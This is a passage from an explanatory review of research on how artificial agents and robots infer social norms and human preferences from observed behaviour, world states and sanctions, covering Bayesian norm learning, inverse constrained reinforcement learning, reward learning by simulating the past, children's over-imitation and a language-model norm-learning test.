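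In a norm-augmented Markov game, the agents also have beliefs about norms. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history, meaning its states and actions so far, and returns 0 if the history complies and 1 if it violates the norm. For example, one norm prohibits stepping onto a square with apples on it in someone else's territory. Another obliges cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is dirty. The function needs the history because nobody can tell from a single moment whether a deadline has passed.

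Each agent starts with a prior probability for every candidate norm. This is the probability that all the agents together will comply with the norm on at least a share 1 − ε of occasions, where ε is a tolerated rate of violations. The agent then maximises its own reward less the expected cost of violating norms:

reward with norms = own reward − Σ P(ν | observations) × C(ν) × ν(own history)

The sum runs over all the candidate norms, and C(ν) is how much the agent minds violating ν. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to an agent, C(ν) is 1, and the agent is 40% sure that a norm forbids taking the apple. Taking the apple is then worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent takes it. In their experiments, Oldenburg and Tan replaced this sum with simpler policies. An agent either obeyed every norm that it thought at least 95% probable, or repeatedly sampled a set of norms according to their probabilities and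 obeyed each set for a while.

The agent revises its beliefs by watching what the others do. For a set of norms N:

P(N | new actions) ∝ P(new actions | N) × P(N)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To work out how probable the actions are under N, the learner calculates Q for each action open to the other agent. Q is the total reward the agent could expect after taking that action if N were in force. The learner then assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, so actions with higher expected reward are more likely, but mistakes are possible.

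A simplified case shows how this makes restraint evidence of a norm. An agent beside an apple in foreign territory can take it, with a Q of 1, or walk past, with a Q of 0. Without a norm, it walks past with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e), or 27%. If a norm lowers the Q of taking the apple by 1, both actions have a Q of 0 and the agent walks past 50% of the time. So each time the learner sees an agent walk past, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.9. Oldenburg and Tan gave every candidate norm a prior probability of 5%, which ten such observations would raise to 96%.

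The factor depends on the learner's belief that the other agents want apples. Agents who disliked apples would also walk past them, and the learner would then believe in a rule that nobody holds. The experiments didn't test this case, because every agent valued an apple at 1 and the learner used that value in its calculations. Oldenburg and Tan's procedure can separate norms from desires once the learner knows the desires, but their experiments don't show how a newcomer would discover them.

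There is also a practical difficulty. The experiments used 68 candidate norms, which can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets. Oldenburg and Tan avoid comparing them all by updating each candidate as if it was the only norm in force:

P(ν | new actions) ∝ P(new actions | ν alone) × P(ν)

Updating each norm separately makes the calculation feasible, but the same conduct can then count as evidence for several norms. If cleaners always clean the river once it is 30% dirty, they also comply with a norm to clean it at 40%, so the learner can infer both norms. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could detect that the stricter norm makes the looser one unnecessary.

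### What a newcomer learned in 300 steps

Oldenburg and Tan ran their agents in Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's simulator for testing how agents interact. In their version, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Agents can be cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians", and each has a territory. Three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations, one of which required farmers to give cleaners apples for their work. A fourth agent joined them for 300 steps without knowing the norms, and the researchers repeated this 13 times.

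When the experienced agents followed the norms, the group's total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried up. Without the norms, fields dried up quickly. The newcomer came to believe most of the five norms within the 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions. But the newcomer started with a list of candidate norms and a model of how the world worked, which those methods lack.

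It also accepted many norms that did not exist. In the table, precision is the share of accepted norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that it accepted. Both measures count norms, whereas those in Cranefield and colleagues' test count journeys.

| Part of the episode completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 25% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% |
| 75% | 34% | 79% |
| 100% | 32% | 83% |

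By the end, the newcomer had accepted about four of the five real norms and roughly nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, just 6% of the norms the newcomer accepted were real. As the newcomer watched for longer, it found more real norms but accepted false ones at a faster rate.

Some of the errors came from overlapping norms, and others from states of the world that never arose. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move while more than 55% of the river was dirty. Nobody had moved in those conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call this an accidentally fulfilled prohibition.

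The newcomer made the opposite error with the farmers' duty to pay. A farmer had to run after its cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed to catch it. The newcomer counted these failures as evidence against the norm, and after 300 steps it still assigned the norm a probability of only 40% on average. A learner that reasons this way would miss the many human duties that are hard to fulfil.

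### When others don't know the norms, or don't follow them

The learner interprets other agents' actions by assuming that they know the norms for certain and plan to comply. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that this may be wrong, because the other agents may be uncertain too, but defend it as a simplification that spares the learner from working out what every other agent believes. The assumption was true in the experiment with three experienced agents but not in two further experiments.

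In one of these experiments, a novice took over an agent's role whenever that agent died. Two agents filled each of the three roles, and three of the six knew the norms at the start. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps.

The difference arose partly because a novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also drew a new set of norms to obey every ten steps, so a cleaner might set off for the river and give up on the way. An observer that assumes everyone knows the norms treats an abandoned trip as evidence that no duty exists. It then becomes less likely to clean the river itself, which gives the others less to learn from.

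In the other experiment, three novices had no experienced agent to watch. Each tried out randomly drawn norms for 15 steps at a time while observing the other two, and they eventually agreed on a set of norms. Oldenburg and Tan present this as agents with different beliefs coming to share the same ones, but the initial differences were modest because every candidate norm had the same prior probability of 5%. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. For example, "Don't move while facing east" appears to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. Each novice mistook the others' guesses for knowledge, so conformity led to more conformity, and their agreement was not evidence that they had discovered anything.

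Assuming that people mostly comply can do as much damage. Suppose both doors of the common room are equally convenient again, and there is a norm against using the left door, but people choose to follow it only 30% of the time. Of 20 visitors, about 13 will leave by the right door and 7 by the left. A robot that considers only conduct and assumes 90% compliance will put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 against the norm existing. With the correct rate, it would put them at about 1.2 to 1 in favour, leaving the question open.

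Reprimands would correct the robot's mistake, because each one multiplies the odds by 98. Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments to focus on how agents learn what a norm requires, and they built in the motivation to comply. They point out that their framework could include sanctions, both as evidence that a norm exists and as a reason to follow it. Without sanctions, their learner can barely detect a norm that people often break, even if they always resent others breaking it.

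### Explaining a detour by a hidden constraint

Roboticists have worked on a similar problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes someone's conduct and infers the reward function that the person is maximising. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner instead infers what the person is not allowed to do, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as the implicit constraints that experts adhere to in their demonstrations.

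Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner the reward function, such as "reach the goal by a short path", and have it explain why people take a longer one. They assume that the probability of a path depends on its total reward R:

P(path) = e^R ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of e^R over all paths the constraints allow. Adding a constraint removes paths from this sum, which makes the remaining paths more probable. The constraint that best explains the observations therefore removes the largest share of attractive paths without removing any path that somebody took.

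Suppose the route through the left door has a reward of −1 and the longer route through the right door has a reward of −2. Without constraints, a visitor uses the right door 27% of the time. If the left door is off limits, the visitor always uses the right door, so each right-door exit multiplies the odds that the constraint exists by 3.7. Now suppose the left route is less convenient, with a reward of −6. Visitors would use the right door 98% of the time even without a constraint, so each exit multiplies the odds by only 1.02. As in the car park calculation, people's behavior provides little evidence about a rule against something they don't want to do.

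The formula favors the constraint that removes the most paths without removing an observed one, which would forbid everything that nobody was seen to do. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one small constraint at a time, each covering a single place, action or feature of the surroundings. The learner stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed paths. The designer sets the limit for that improvement, and the learner adds false constraints if it is too low or misses real ones if it is too high.

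They tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner had already worked out a reward function from walks across the same floor when it was empty. It detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. A similar comparison is useful for norms. Someone who knows how the residents used the corridor before the current rule, or how they move about in another building, has independent evidence of what they like.

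*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to worlds too large for the learner to consider every place and action separately. In its example, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world there is a lion on it. An expert takes the upper bridge, and a learner that knows only that speed is rewarded can infer that there is some reason to avoid the lower one.

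Anwar and colleagues use a neural network to score how acceptable each action is. They train an agent to collect as much reward as it can within the current constraints, then compare its paths with the expert's. They adjust the network to lower the scores of actions that the agent takes and the expert avoids, and repeat. A penalty keeps the network from adding unnecessary constraints. They report that the constraints carry over to agents with different bodies or rewards. This is an advantage over copying the expert's path, which is only right for an agent with the same goal.

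People may be avoiding an obstacle or a lion rather than following a norm, though. Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as anything infeasible or prohibited, and their examples include both a speed limit and the limits of a car's engine. So their method can show that people have a reason to avoid the left door, but it can't distinguish a locked door from a forbidden one. It also needs demonstrations with no violations. If one visitor uses the left door, the learner can no longer infer the constraint, however many people object. In a real community, this requirement would rule out most of the norms a newcomer has to learn.

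### Why a constraint and a dislike can look the same

These methods start with a known reward function because they could not otherwise tell constraints from rewards. Suppose a nurse never takes a shortcut through a corridor, though it would save her 3 units of effort. A constraint may forbid it, or she may dislike walking through the corridor as much as she dislikes 5 units of effort. Both explanations predict the same routes. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a learner can in general represent a constraint as a penalty in the reward function. It adds that such a reward function may give wrong predictions when the surroundings or the constraints change.

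For example, suppose the short cut saves the nurse 20 units one day. If she merely dislikes the corridor, she will now use it, whereas a strict constraint would still keep her out. But this test doesn't work well for norms, because few of them are that strict. A nurse who respects a rule against using the corridor would probably break it to reach a resident who had fallen, just as someone with a strong dislike would. An observer could tell the difference only from her colleagues' conduct and reactions, which her own walks don't reveal.

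Watching people pursue different goals narrows the possible explanations for their conduct. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), conduct in a single task is compatible with infinitely many reward functions, but two reward functions that lead to the same best conduct in every possible task can differ only by a constant. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) applies a similar idea to constraints, such as drivers' need to avoid accidents wherever they are going. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn that learners tend to forbid everything the expert did not do, and they also use varied tasks to counter this. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

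Watching people do different tasks helps show that they avoid a corridor for some lasting reason and not because it was out of their way. That reason may still be a personal dislike, which watching different people can help rule out. If everyone dislikes the corridor because it is cold, neither is enough, and the learner needs to see how people react when someone uses it.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn individual preferences and shared constraints at the same time. Their learner receives paths from people with different tastes and isn't told whose are whose. It estimates how likely each path is to come from each type of person and updates its estimate of what each type prefers. It then adds the shared constraint that most improves the fit to all the paths, and repeats the process. In the test,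 one type of simulated walker liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 paths, the learner recovered both preferences and marked the water as off limits, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither type had happened to visit.

On a grid of 25 squares, Shah and colleagues' method inferred the constraints with an error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume everyone wants the same thing. Most of this improvement must have come from something other than modelling people's differences, because when they ran their method with only one type of walker, its average error over 50 repetitions was 0.027, against 0.023 with two types. The test was also easier than it could have been, because both types of walker disliked water as well as being unable to enter it. A harder test would include some terrain that everyone disliked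 but was free to cross. The method still requires the number of types to be set in advance, and it can't represent a rule that people sometimes break.

Other recent methods are designed to get more out of each demonstration. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner chooses the demonstrator's start and end points so that the resulting path reduces the learner's uncertainty about the constraint. A care robot could do something similar by asking a nurse to fetch an object from just beyond the left door. But the field's test cases are still mostly physical. For example, in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), a quadcopter and a swimmer learn to avoid collisions.

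### Treating whatever people do as obligatory

A designer might choose not to separate norms from preferences. In Scheutz and Little's (2025) *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, the learner treats an action as obligatory if all the demonstrators took it in a given situation. If they acted differently, it treats each of their actions as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry tried to avoid forbidding everything unobserved, but Scheutz and Little do so deliberately, as a cautious starting point that later observations can relax.

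Scheutz and Little tested the method in a simulated supermarket. After 1,000 demonstrations of how to reach the shopping baskets, the learner had found an "obligatory" action for 278 of the 349 squares where it might have had to choose. Because few choices remained, it completed the task nearly every time from the start of its training and broke no norms. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well, and inverse reinforcement learning took around 50 hours on the same task. With a full shopping list, an ordinary reinforcement learner could break norms more than 50 times in a single early run.

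The learner does well here because it doesn't need to know why the demonstrators act as they do. If they never break a norm and actions always have their intended effect, a learner that copies them won't either. But Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one. The demonstrator was an agent trained to reach the baskets in as few steps as possible, so most of the 278 obligations probably describe an efficient route.

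The same thing happens with the more general rules that the learner extracts by comparing two complete shopping trips. It concludes that shoppers must take a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Only the duty to pay matches one of the 12 norms that the simulator enforces; shoppers take a basket, for example, because it is useful.

Confusing the two causes problems when the learner leaves the paths it has seen. If another shopper pushes it onto an unfamiliar square, it treats the square as forbidden and has no information about how to get back. Scheutz and Little suggest that more general obligations or background knowledge could help it recover. They also want robots to justify their conduct by citing the obligations they have learned, such as having to pay before leaving the store. But the same robot would also say that it had to take a basket, and a customer who believed it would learn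 a rule that the shop doesn't have.

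## Inferring rules from the state people leave the world in

A care robot that arrives at night has nobody to watch, but it can still learn something from the empty common room. If a tall house of cards stands on a table, the robot should keep clear of it. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, use this example to ask how people know to do the same. Most people have never come across a house of cards in this way before, and evolution can't have prepared them for it. But they can tell that someone built it, and nobody would take that much trouble without caring about the result.

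*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this reasoning. People arrange the places they live in to suit themselves, so a robot that starts work there can learn from the arrangement what they care about, including things they would forget to mention. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't think to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot can infer that she wants the vase unbroken because it is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it already, and if she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point.

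The inference depends on whether a state takes effort to maintain. Keeping a vase intact takes some care, so an intact vase is evidence of what Alice wants. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a dusty vase isn't evidence of any particular preference, because dust settles on it whatever she wants.

### Adding up the possible pasts

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The learner starts with the observed state s₀, a model of how actions change the world, and a guess at T, the number of steps for which Alice has been acting. It also has a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward in any state is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight, and the learner has to find the weights, written θ. It proceeds as follows:

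1. It guesses some weights.
2. It works out how Alice would behave if those were her weights. Like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, it assumes that people are noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^Q.
3. It considers every history of T steps that could have ended in s₀, and calculates the probability of each by multiplying the probabilities of its actions and their results. The sum of these is the probability of the observed state: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).
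4. For each history, it calculates which change in the weights would make that history more probable. It averages these changes, counting the likelier histories more heavily.
5. It adjusts the weights in that direction and repeats the process until p(s₀ | θ) stops rising.

Step 4 applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to every path Alice might have taken instead of one observed path. The learner also starts from a prior that favours small weights, so it gives a feature a large weight only if that helps explain the state.

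In a simplified version of the vase room, Alice wants to cross the room. The straight path goes over the vase, and there are two detours, one over a carpet and one over bare floor, each requiring 1 unit of effort. The robot arrives afterwards and finds the vase intact, so it can infer that Alice took a detour, but not which one. If she cares only about effort, the straight path has a Q of 0 and each detour has a Q of −1. The probability of an intact vase is then 2e⁻¹ ÷ (1 + 2e⁻¹), or 42%. This probability changes if she has other preferences.

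| What Alice wants besides saving effort | Q, straight path | Q, carpet | Q, bare floor | Probability of an intact vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1 | −1 | 42% |
| To avoid breaking the vase (worth 3) | −3 | −1 | −1 | 94% |
| To break the vase (worth 3) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4% |
| To avoid breaking the vase (worth 3) and to walk on carpet (worth 1) | −3 | 0 | −1 | 96% |

One crossing makes it 2.2 times more probable that Alice cares about the vase, relative to her wanting only to save effort. If the vase is intact after ten crossings, she must have taken a detour every time, because a broken vase stays broken. If the crossings are treated as separate choices, the factor rises to about 2,800. Ten detours can be combined in 1,024 ways, and the inference doesn't require identifying which one happened. The same ten crossings make a liking for carpets only 1.3 times more probable. In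 the full-sized room, Shah and colleagues' learner also gave carpets a small positive weight, because the routes to Alice's door mostly crossed them.

An intact vase is better evidence of a prohibition than weeks of watching people, because it shows that no one broke it on any of the occasions when they could have. This inference works only for acts that leave a lasting mark, and a forbidden corridor, for example, looks the same whether or not anyone has walked down it.

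### Vases, trains and apples

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds, one of which had two versions of the task. In most of them, the robot's instructions left out something that Alice wanted. The robot added the weights it had inferred to those in its instructions, and the researchers tuned a multiplier to balance the two. The researchers compared this robot with one that only followed instructions, one that was also penalized for changing any feature, and one that was penalized for making some states of the world impossible to reach again.

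| What Alice wanted | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost possibilities | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The same, with a moving toy train in the room | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples, without being told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
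| Keep the train supplied with batteries, without being told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's usual route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot that avoided all change stepped on the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, since the train moves by itself. In the orchard, the learner inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, because the basket had started empty and now held two apples. In the battery world, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. The learner inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because either motive would explain why she used one up.

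The distant vase was intact only because Alice had no reason to go near it, so its condition was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. When the researchers did not tell the learner where Alice had started, it also considered journeys that would have taken her past the vase, and the robot then avoided it. This was the right result, but it depended partly on journeys Alice may never have made.

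A wrong guess at T, the length of time Alice had been acting, also caused errors. If the learner assumed that she had taken only one or two actions, it learned little, because those actions could have served many goals. If it assumed too long a history, it still learned what not to break but missed tasks she wanted done. For example, if it assumed that Alice had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that she didn't care much about apples.

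The other assumptions are at least as demanding. According to Shah and Krasheninnikov, the algorithm relies heavily on knowledge of how the world works, which a robot can't learn from one look at a room. Without the knowledge that dust settles by itself, it might infer that Alice wanted her vase dusty. The list of features matters too, because an algorithm that could use any reward could assign 1 to the exact state it found and 0 to every other. That reward would explain the state perfectly and make every change look bad.

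Shah and colleagues also warn that RLSP's tolerance of wrong guesses may not hold outside their grid worlds. People make long plans, and a learner that sees the world partway through one may infer the wrong reward. For example, a robot that first entered the common room while decorators were painting it would find the chairs stacked under sheets, and might try to keep them there.

### Running the simulation backwards

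Adding up every possible history is feasible only in a tiny world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead sample a few likely histories by working backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts the last action, another predicts the state before it, and the two alternate for up to ten steps. The learner then simulates forwards from the state it has reached, using its current estimate of the reward, and compares the two runs. If the vase is intact in the backward run but broken in the forward run, the learner lowers the reward for broken vases. A further network learns to represent each state by 30 numbers, which serve as the features, so nobody has to supply them.

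This version, Deep RLSP, learned to control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The researchers trained an agent on the true reward for a task, took snapshots of it in action, and gave the learner only the snapshots. These included each joint's speed, which makes the task easier than learning from a photograph. The table gives the scores with ten snapshots, averaged over three runs. The last column is for a much simpler learner rewarded for staying close to the average snapshot.

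| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Staying close to the average snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

For running and hopping, simulating the past added little or made the result worse, but it helped with less ordinary skills. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, although it sometimes fell on its back. The simpler learner produced nothing similar. A jump was harder to learn and took 50 snapshots. The simpler learner also failed in several of the original grid worlds. In the battery world, it inferred that nobody should use up the batteries, because it copied the state it saw without working out how that state came about.

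Ten steps is a very short past from which to learn how people live. Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train, and when they extended the backward simulation to 30 steps, errors accumulated and the results got worse. Agents trained longer on the inferred reward also did worse at the two skills, tending to fall or turn somersaults when they should have balanced. An inferred reward of this kind is therefore a poor target for heavy optimization. The snapshots also came from an agent with the same body as the learner, whereas a care robot would have to learn from people whose bodies and jobs differ from its own.

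People seem to reason in a similar way. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 participants plans of rooms in which someone had dropped cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door the person had entered by and which corner the person was heading for. The researchers' model added up the paths that passed through the crumbs, and its predictions correlated at 0.94 with participants' answers. The original version needed over 300,000 sampled paths for each goal. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, achieved comparable results with ten by tracing paths backwards from the observed position. In the crumbs experiment, however, participants knew that the person had walked directly from a door to one of three corners, whereas a newcomer to a real community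 has no such list of possible purposes.

Researchers have recently tried to get more evidence from the scene or to answer a narrower question about it. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) calls inferring what has just happened from the aftermath "extremely ill-posed", because too many pasts fit the same evidence. It narrows them down with heat and ultraviolet cameras, which pick up fading traces of recent contact. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot must put away new objects in keeping with what is already on the shelves and with earlier observations of the same user. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe such choices by four readable reasons: an object fits the space, is easy to reach, belongs with related things, or is where people usually expect to find it.

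### From a preference to a norm

RLSP returns a reward, which describes what Alice wants. She may keep her vase intact because she is fond of it, and if she lives alone, there may be no norm involved. Even Fashae and colleagues' fourth reason, which comes closest to a norm, concerns only where people expect to find things, and they may not mind if someone puts the teapot elsewhere. *EgoAsk* (2026), which reviews what household robots learn about people's belongings, lists the social norms that come with ownership separately from preferences about where things go. A robot could learn where a resident keeps her letters without learning whether it is allowed to touch them.

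To treat the result as a norm, the learner needs evidence that several people share the restraint. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest splitting the reward into a part for each person's current task, such as reaching the black door, and a part for what should stay unchanged, such as the vase. The second part would be largely the same for everyone, so a learner could find it by looking at a place where many people had pursued different goals. They also suggest representing this shared part as a set of constraints. They propose this as future work and don't test it.

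Suppose the split worked, and the house of cards had survived a week in a common room used by thirty residents. The robot could conclude that they all took care not to knock it down. It still couldn't tell whether they would object if someone knocked it down, or whether each of them just happened to like it. Sanctions seldom leave physical traces, so the learner usually has to get this evidence from people.

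The exceptions are objects that someone has put there as a message. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, gives examples such as a hat on a seat, a rope a few inches above a lawn, and a chair in a parking space that someone has cleared of snow. Anyone could step over the rope, but it works because people infer that somebody put it there to keep them off. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, found that people in the United States and among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, could work out such meanings without any existing convention. RLSP does not model this inference because it assumes that Alice arranges things only to suit herself, so it would probably infer that she liked having a rope there.

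Even an object left deliberately as a message shows only that one person wants others to keep off. A chair left in a parking space, for example, reflects a norm only if the neighbours respect such claims.

### Worn lawns, missing ramps and litter

RLSP assumes that one person, Alice, produced everything in the scene it observes. If a bare path runs across a lawn beside a sign telling people to keep off the grass, RLSP must attribute both to Alice, and it might infer that she likes signs and dislikes walking around the lawn. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a real environment results from many people acting at once, each limited by the others, and that this will probably require new algorithms.

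A learner that allowed for a gardener and many walkers would do better, but it could still misjudge how many people obey. If 1,000 people pass the lawn each day and 50 of them cut across, that makes about 18,000 crossings a year, which could well kill the grass. The other 950 keep to the paving and leave no mark. If all 1,000 cut across, the path would look much the same. The path is therefore good evidence that some people break the rule but poor evidence of the compliance rate, which a learner needs to interpret conduct. The path also doesn't show whether it is older than the sign. New grass growing on it would suggest that people have begun to obey, and fresh seed would suggest that someone is still trying to uphold the rule.

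If a building's only entrance is up a flight of steps and nobody has built a ramp in thirty years, a learner would conclude that people there don't want one, just as it would conclude that Alice can't care much about apples if she picked two in 100 steps. But those who need a ramp may never have had the money or authority to build it, and some have never been inside to leave any other trace. Lindner and colleagues say that a learner must separate what a person deliberately arranged from what she couldn't control. For one person in a simulated room, the laws of physics largely determine what she can control. In a community, it also depends on who has power over what, which a model of physics doesn't include. RLSP's inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, so the robot would give extra weight to a state that reflects past exclusion.

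Litter shows that a state can result from everyone's choices without being what anyone wants. If visitors drop handbills in a car park, a learner could correctly infer that they cared more about avoiding a walk to the bin than about adding one more piece of paper. It would be wrong to infer that they approve of the littered floor, since most people disapprove of littering. Neglect can also produce a state nobody wants. In Lindner and colleagues' example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess is little evidence of how clean he would like it to be. A clean floor can mislead a learner too, if visitors drop litter all day and a cleaner removes it at night.

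Accidental patterns can also look intentional, as when the wind blew litter into a neat line in Cialdini and colleagues' car park. In a review of how people interpret physical traces, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that even infants associate order with someone having created it, and that people tend to see agents where there are none. But people stop inferring an agent when something like gravity could have produced the order, and small flaws in a tower of blocks help them notice that someone built it. A robot would need to understand natural causes similarly well to avoid inferring rules from the effects of weather.

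Some states reflect the wishes of people who died long ago. An old house converted into a care home may still have a narrow back staircase that its first owners built for servants. A learner that thinks the present staff built the staircase might infer that cleaners ought to use it. If the learner knows that the staircase was there before any of the staff arrived, it will infer nothing from the staircase's existence. A learner unsure of the starting state should make a weaker inference. When Shah and colleagues didn't reveal how many apples had been in the basket at the start, the learner still inferred that Alice wanted apples, but gave them less weight.

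The converse error is to overlook things that people value but never had to arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. Upkeep is a better guide to what living people care about, because a hedge stays clipped only while someone keeps clipping it, whereas a stone staircase will stand for a century even if everyone ignores it.

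## Telling an enforced rule from a habit, and how well AI agents do it

Suppose the residents of the care home do three things whenever they fetch their afternoon tea. They wait behind a line on the floor, take a cup from the left end of the shelf, and tap the urn twice before filling the cup. The staff insist on one of these steps, and the other two are habits. A newcomer has to work out which of the behaviors it observes are enforced by the community. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call this the attribution problem and test whether language models can solve it.

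A step's usefulness doesn't show whether it is an enforced rule or a habit. Taking the nearest cup saves time, but nobody minds if someone takes another. The staff may scold anyone who doesn't tap the urn, even though tapping it does nothing for the tea. Researchers call an enforced norm a silly rule if its content makes no material difference to anyone. Dress codes and greeting rituals are common examples. Li and colleagues point out that people punish breaches of silly rules as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent real harm, and some researchers think silly rules help hold a community together. A robot that ignored every rule without an apparent purpose would break many that people care about.

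Watching the same routine repeatedly doesn't help either. If a thousand residents perform all three steps, the robot has equally good evidence for three different norms. It learns much more from someone who leaves a step out. If someone fails to tap the urn, silence is strong evidence against a norm of tapping and a scolding is strong evidence for one, as in Cranefield and colleagues' calculation. But if that person also stepped over the line, the scolding could have been for either.

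### Children who copy too much

Children also have to decide which parts of an adult's behavior to copy, and psychologists use puzzle boxes to study how they decide. In the usual procedure, described in a review by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), an adult taps a box with a stick, then opens a door in the box and takes out a reward. The tapping plainly has no effect on the door. Children under two often skip the tapping, but most older children tap the box before they open it.

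Psychologists call this over-imitation, because the children copy a step that doesn't help achieve the goal. The word is slightly misleading, since a step with no effect on the box could still be part of a rule for opening it. For a newcomer to a community, copying is excessive only if neither the task nor any enforced norm requires the action. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) reports that the tendency appears between 18 months and three years of age and increases into adulthood. The paper connects it with learning conventions and rituals, which have no obvious function and could hardly be discovered by a child practising alone.

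Children often seem to think the tapping is a norm. When a puppet opens the box without tapping, many tell it that it has made a mistake. They object if the adult presented the whole sequence as an activity with its own name ("This is how daxing is done"), but not if the adult only invited them to open the box. They also copy the tapping more when people who have performed it are watching.

Whether children copy a pointless step also depends on the damage it does. In *Rational over-imitation* (2016), an experiment that Keupp and colleagues summarise, the step sometimes destroyed a valuable object belonging to someone else. When it did, children copied it significantly less often and were less critical of a third party who left it out. They still copied it more when the adult had presented it as a convention than as a way to get the reward. The children apparently weighed the convention against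 the damage.

Psychologists disagree about whether norms explain the copying. Children might copy whatever an adult does on purpose, without asking what each step is for. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested this with 89 preschoolers, using one model who had wronged someone and another who had helped. The children copied both models' pointless steps equally, and preferred the helper only once they knew that the task had more than one solution. If they were copying to follow norms and get on with the model, they should have refused to copy the wrongdoer's pointless steps. Some copying may therefore be a rule of thumb that children apply before they consider any norm.

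### A debate that a newcomer has to earn its way into

Wynn and colleagues built a community of language models in which a newcomer benefits from copying the right behavior. The newcomer and two background agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Only the background agents know a norm about how to write messages. If the newcomer's latest message satisfies the norm, they share their reasoning, which tends to improve the newcomer's answers. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

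There are 48 possible norms. Some require ordinary features of a text, such as a lightning-bolt emoji, a farewell phrase or fewer than 30 words. Others use invented words, such as beginning a message with "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". Because the rules are arbitrary, a model can't follow them by recalling good manners from its training. The sanction is silence, which doesn't indicate what was wrong with the message. Over 50 questions, the newcomer only observes at first, then participates more and more.

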